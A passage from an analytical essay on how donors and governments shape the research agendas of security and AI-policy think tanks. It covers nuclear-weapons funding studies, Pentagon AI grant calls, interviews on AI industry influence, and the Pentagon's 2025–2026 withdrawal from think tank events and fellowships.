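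Egeland and Pelopidas started with the top 40 foreign policy think tanks and the top 40 defense think tanks in a 2017 University of Pennsylvania ranking. Because the lists overlapped, this gave them 53 organizations. They dropped seven that published too little about their donors, and also Transparency International, whose focus on corruption they considered too narrow. They then searched the donor lists and annual reports of the remaining 45 for companies that make or maintain nuclear weapons and for 39 governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence.

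Of the 45 think tanks, 58 percent received money from such companies, 91 percent from such governments, and 56 percent from both. Egeland and Pelopidas conclude that effectively all of them took money from at least one of these sources, though their percentages imply 93 percent (58 + 91 − 56), or 42 of the 45. Nine of the think tanks were part of governments or formally linked to them, which may explain the other three.

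This measure is very broad. A small grant from Norway's foreign ministry would count even if it paid for research on fisheries, because Norway belongs to NATO. Egeland and Pelopidas acknowledge that the amounts varied widely and that they could not tell which team within a think tank received the money. The near-universal figure is therefore weak evidence of how much any of these organizations depends on nuclear interests.

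### Censorship, self-censorship and filtering

The interviews are more informative. In 2020 and 2021, Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think tank staff and four people who had managed grants, two for governments, one for a defense contractor and one for a foundation. They chose some interviewees at random and others deliberately, and found more through interviewees' suggestions.

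Direct censorship was rare. One senior researcher resigned after a think tank canceled their project, and said the director had blamed pressure from the main funder. Another analyst's managers told them to avoid their field of expertise because it was controversial with a large donor. In both cases the order came from the host, and the analyst knew the donor's wishes only secondhand, so it is hard to tell from interviews like these whether the donor made demands or the manager was nervous.

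Self-censorship was much more common. Seven or eight of the nine analysts admitted to it, and one said they avoided topics this way "all the time". This is unusually direct evidence of agenda capture, because an analyst who shelves an idea knows what they would otherwise have studied. But analysts may misremember, and they may blame a donor when they would have dropped the idea anyway.

Some funders openly wanted this effect. The contractor's grant manager had little interest in the research and hoped that recipients would hesitate to contradict the company's interests. A former official from a government that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons said that the government's main deterrent against criticism was its power to refuse future grants.

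Egeland and Pelopidas think a third mechanism, which they call filtering, matters most. Donors seldom change what an analyst concludes, but they help decide which analysts have jobs and which subjects get funding across the whole field. An analyst who sincerely supports nuclear deterrence may never feel any pressure.

Thirteen interviews are enough to show that these things happen but not how often. Egeland and Pelopidas acknowledge this and present their evidence as making the idea plausible rather than proving it. They also left out donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons, so their study can't show whether analysts with disarmament grants feel just as unable to defend deterrence. *Nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis*, a summary of their work, notes that their own program in Paris refuses money from nuclear weapons stakeholders. This policy frees them from the conflict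 they describe, but it also gives them a reason to recommend it to others.

### Who pays security think tanks

The Quincy Institute, a think tank in Washington, keeps a public database of think tank funding. *Big Ideas and Big Money* (Freeman and Cleveland-Stout, 2025) describes the first version, which covered the top 50 US foreign policy think tanks over five years. According to the institute's *Think Tank Funding in America*, these organizations received $1.5 billion from the US government, $110 million from foreign governments and $35 million from Pentagon contractors. The US government supplied 91 percent of the money from these three sources. RAND probably received much of the US government money.

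An update in March 2026 extended the list to 75 think tanks. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) reports 2024 donations of more than $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from Pentagon contractors. Canada was the largest foreign government donor, with $4.4 million. The Atlantic Council ($2.53 million), the Center for a New American Security ($1.42 million) and the Aspen Institute ($625,000) together received almost two-thirds of the contractor money. Northrop Grumman gave the most of any contractor, followed by MITRE, the nonprofit that manages JASON.

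These totals are minimums, because about 40 percent of the 75 think tanks disclose no donors. The share was over a third in the first version, but the list has grown since then, so the difference doesn't show that think tanks became more secretive.

The Quincy Institute has its own policy goal, which is to move US foreign policy away from endless war. It released the 2026 figures two weeks after the United States attacked Iran and suggested that they might explain why so many think tanks supported the war. The data can't test this very well, because three of the organizations that the institute criticizes for promoting the war, including the American Enterprise Institute, disclose no donors, so nobody can compare their funding with their views. Freeman (2023) was more careful in an earlier brief, *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*. He found a correlation between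 arms industry money and think tanks' recommendations, and said he had not tried to establish a cause.

The database also leaves out foundations and private donors, who pay for much of the research on AI policy. Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND would not appear in it.

### Military grant calls for AI research

A grant call records what a funder wanted before any researcher applied. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) downloaded 46,175 calls from the US government's grants website. They kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department and then only the PDF files, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They built a search engine for these documents, grouped calls reissued from year to year, and used a topic model, a program that sorts passages by the words they share. Then they read selected documents closely.

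Their first finding concerns "basic research", which the department defines as the pursuit of knowledge without a specific application in mind. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship uses this definition but immediately adds that the work must relate to long-term national security needs. Another call for basic research, on sensing with lasers, mentions artillery targeting as a possible use. Widder and colleagues argue that the label lets academics take military money without thinking about war, while the calls steer their proposals toward military uses.

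They also found a recurring pattern that they call "one small problem". The department praises a method and then asks for research to make it work in military conditions, so both successes and failures become reasons for more research. In a 2021 call, for example, the department praised the success of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, at chess and Go, but doubted that the method would work on practical problems.

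These calls emphasized control theory in the late 2000s, then shifted to big data and the study of networks around 2012. As late as 2018, the department complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most current AI, and several calls banned it. By 2021, AI had spread into calls about other fields. The fellowship's neuroscience section, for example, covered sleep deprivation and recovery from brain injuries in 2016, but later versions mostly covered how the brain could inspire better AI and how soldiers could connect to it.

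The sponsor and academic researchers influenced each other. New techniques usually appeared in the sponsor's calls shortly after they became popular among academics. A 2013 revision of a call for social science changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm in use at the time. Kevles would recognize this as scientists shaping the military's program. A university program could therefore move toward AI at the same time as its sponsor without either one leading.

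Widder and colleagues did not examine the grants that followed, so they can't show what researchers did with the money. Their reading is openly critical of US military power, and they chose documents to illustrate the department's aims rather than to measure them. A useful next step would be to count the share of calls that mention AI each year.

### Shared ideas in the AI safety community

Foundations and wealthy individuals can shape a field in a similar way. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the people who work on catastrophic risks from AI as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's online forums and career advice, its forecasts about AI, its research papers, and its prize competitions.

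Money helped this community grow quickly. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund, and many of the grants went to organizations and people who already held the community's ideas, which is another example of filtering. The fund dissolved after Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt the same year, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community still thriving. It evidently did not depend on that one donor, although other donors with similar concerns remained.

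Members of the AI safety community work in companies, universities and policy organizations. If they read the same forums and got career advice from the same people, a program could move from a university to a nonprofit and keep its research questions, because its staff never relied on the host for those questions. The community also built its own institutions outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that these researchers escaped some of academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

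Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study rival groups in depth, such as researchers who focus on AI's present harms. Those groups also have conferences, donors and shared assumptions, so the study can't show that the AI safety community is unusually closed.

### Expert interviews on industry influence

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied companies. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews on AI policy: two with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with US civil society groups, and four with European and British ones. They found interviewees through lists of experts, web searches and personal referrals, and did not contact anyone who worked at a company developing general-purpose AI. Two members of the team sorted the answers independently.

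| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Policymakers' respect for technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The interviewer showed people a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, so the list may have influenced some answers. But the experts also gave specific examples, with some saying that companies present regulation as a way to lose a race with China, or draw officials into technical details that the companies know best. In three interviews, people said that think tanks face pressures similar to those on academics. A former congressional staffer said that companies can support people "who genuinely have ideological commitments" that match their own instead of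 paying anyone to change their views. Egeland and Pelopidas heard similar accounts about nuclear policy.

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They also named 14 goals that regulation should serve, which makes it hard to agree on what would count as capture.

The study itself illustrates how funding and scope can interact. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center carried it out with money from gifts, and Open Philanthropy was among the center's donors that year. Wei and colleagues examined harmful influence by companies only, which excluded influence by foundations. They acknowledge this limit, citing an earlier version of Ahmed's research as an example of influence from elsewhere, and it may well have been sensible for a small project. Nothing suggests that a donor asked for it. Still, someone who read only the findings would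 have no reason to notice that foundations had been left out.

A larger study of news coverage partly matches the interviews. Birhane and colleagues defined 27 mechanisms by which companies can capture regulation. They tested their categories on 25 articles, added 75 more from Reuters, and found 249 instances in the 100 articles. The two most frequent categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and evading the law or stretching its meaning. The second hardly came up in Wei's interviews, probably because few rules for general-purpose AI were in force in early 2024. News articles cover companies' public arguments well but are a poor source for what they do in private, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs.

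They also point out that large technology companies have sponsored FAccT, the conference that published their study. FAccT accepted a very hostile paper despite this sponsorship.

### Safeguards for findings and for questions

Most think tanks insist that they don't depend on any single donor. Many publish lists of donors, and some have rules on editorial independence. Funders can reply that they want objective analysis, and Egeland and Pelopidas agree that many do. RAND responded similarly to the dispute over Biden's AI order, stressing that policymakers had asked for its advice. These replies mostly concern whether a donor can change a finding, and fewer of them explain who chose the research question.

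| Safeguard | Effect on findings | Effect on the choice of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Public list of donors | Readers know whose interests to look for | Very little |
| Funders named for each project | Readers can check a report against its funder's interests | Readers can see which subjects attract money |
| Many donors | No single donor can easily demand a conclusion | Helps only if the donors want different things |
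| Independence policy | A sponsor agrees not to interfere | The sponsor still decides which project to pay for |
| Staff withdraw when they have a conflict | Protects a particular study | Little, unless managers also withdraw from planning |
| Funding that is hard to cancel | Analysts can publish bad news | Strong, if the analysts choose their subjects |
| Refusing money from interested parties | Removes the most obvious pressure | Partial, because other donors have interests too |

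Disclosure is the most common remedy, but it usually covers only the institution's funding as a whole. The Quincy Institute gives each think tank up to five stars, with one for updating its donor list every year, one for making the list public, one for having no anonymous donors of $10,000 or more, and two for disclosing exact amounts. A think tank could therefore earn all five without saying which donor paid for which report. Responsible Statecraft (2021), the institute's magazine, reported that most think tanks that name their funders do not break down the funding by program, and that they seldom do so for individual reports.

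The Center for Regulation in Europe, a think tank, has better safeguards. Giorgio Monti, a Tilburg University professor and a fellow at the center, said in a discussion published by ProMarket that it lists the funders of each project and gives sponsors its independence policy before they sign up. This should protect Monti's conclusions fairly well, but it doesn't help with studies that no sponsor wants to fund.

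Having many donors protects analysts' freedom less reliably than think tanks suggest. One analyst whom Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed said that it gave them more freedom, but another said that satisfying several donors at once had reduced their arguments to a bland consensus. Donors also tended to agree on nuclear weapons, so adding another did not make it easier to question deterrence. One analyst was reassured that their main funder could not easily withdraw its money, which suggests that the terms of a grant matter as much as the number of donors.

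Some organizations have displeased a funder and survived. JASON told the Pentagon that AI might be too unreliable for some weapons, and CNA told the Navy that moving ships into the reserves would save little. Both sponsors had asked the question, and disliked or might have disliked the answer. Work on questions that a funder would rather avoid seems riskier. One interviewee's former think tank had published a lot of criticism of nuclear deterrence, and it closed after its largest donor, a government, suddenly canceled its funding. The interviewee was certain that the cancellation was political, though the government might explain it differently.

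Most of the experts in Wei's study doubted that transparency rules would limit industry influence enough. But transparency about individual projects would still help anyone trying to measure agenda capture.

### The Pentagon withdraws from think tank events

Donor rules don't help a think tank that loses its audience. In July 2025, the Pentagon withdrew its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum, a large annual conference on national security, a day before it began. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the forum's values "do not align with the values of the DoD", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon pulls speakers from Aspen Security Forum day before event* (2025). The Aspen Security Forum (2025) replied that it had long welcomed officials from both parties and that its invitations remained open.

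About a week later, the department suspended participation in all think tank events. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon Halts Participation in Think Tank Events* (2025), which cited Politico, the order covered officers, civil servants and senior enlisted leaders, and singled out a security conference in Halifax, Canada, as one to skip. Officials who won approval for a future event would have to submit their remarks in advance. Bertuca (2025), in *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events*, reported that the department's public affairs office would check whether each event fit the administration's values.

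Some limits on think tank events were reasonable, since foreign governments and defense contractors often pay for them and use them to reach officials, as Fox News' *Pentagon freezes out DC think tanks* explains. But the department said it judged events by political values, not by who paid for them. It also turned to friendlier outlets such as Steve Bannon's "War Room", according to Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (2025), so it changed its audience and sources more than it withdrew from public debate.

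It is unclear when, or whether, the department lifted the suspension. In February 2026, the Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026), a memo by Hegseth, also canceled 93 fellowships for senior officers at 22 institutions, starting in the 2026–27 academic year. Fifteen were at seven think tanks and similar nonprofits, including Brookings, the Atlantic Council and the Center for a New American Security. Another six were at Georgetown, the forecasting program's first host. Officers already in the programs could finish. Carrie Lee, a former professor of military education, told NOTUS that the department was cutting itself off from research just as it was embracing AI.

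The memo also lists 21 possible new partners, all universities, military colleges or government centers. They had to offer intellectual freedom, but also "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department". The second condition gives an institution that wants fellows a reason to avoid some subjects, even though no research money is at stake.

The Atlantic Council and the Center for a New American Security were also the two largest known recipients of contractor money in 2024. Arms industry support evidently did not protect their relationship with the Pentagon, so it is risky to treat contractors and defense officials as a single interest. RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses are not on the list of cancellations, although a 2025 U.S. Navy notice shows officers at both. Both run study centers for the Pentagon, which might have protected them, but their fellowships may also have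 fallen under different rules. If closeness to the Pentagon did protect them, a program that wants military readers now has a stronger reason to join a defense center, and more of the programs that move to one will have done so to reach those readers.

Losing officials could eventually cost a think tank money as well. One of Egeland and Pelopidas's interviewees said that some funders cared little about research and mainly wanted a place to meet people. A conference without Pentagon speakers is worth less to such a funder. The seven nonprofits might respond by writing more for Congress or allied governments, or by criticizing the department more freely now that they have less to lose. Testing this will be difficult because the United States attacked Iran the day after Hegseth signed the memo, which would have changed any think tank's topics that spring regardless of the memo.
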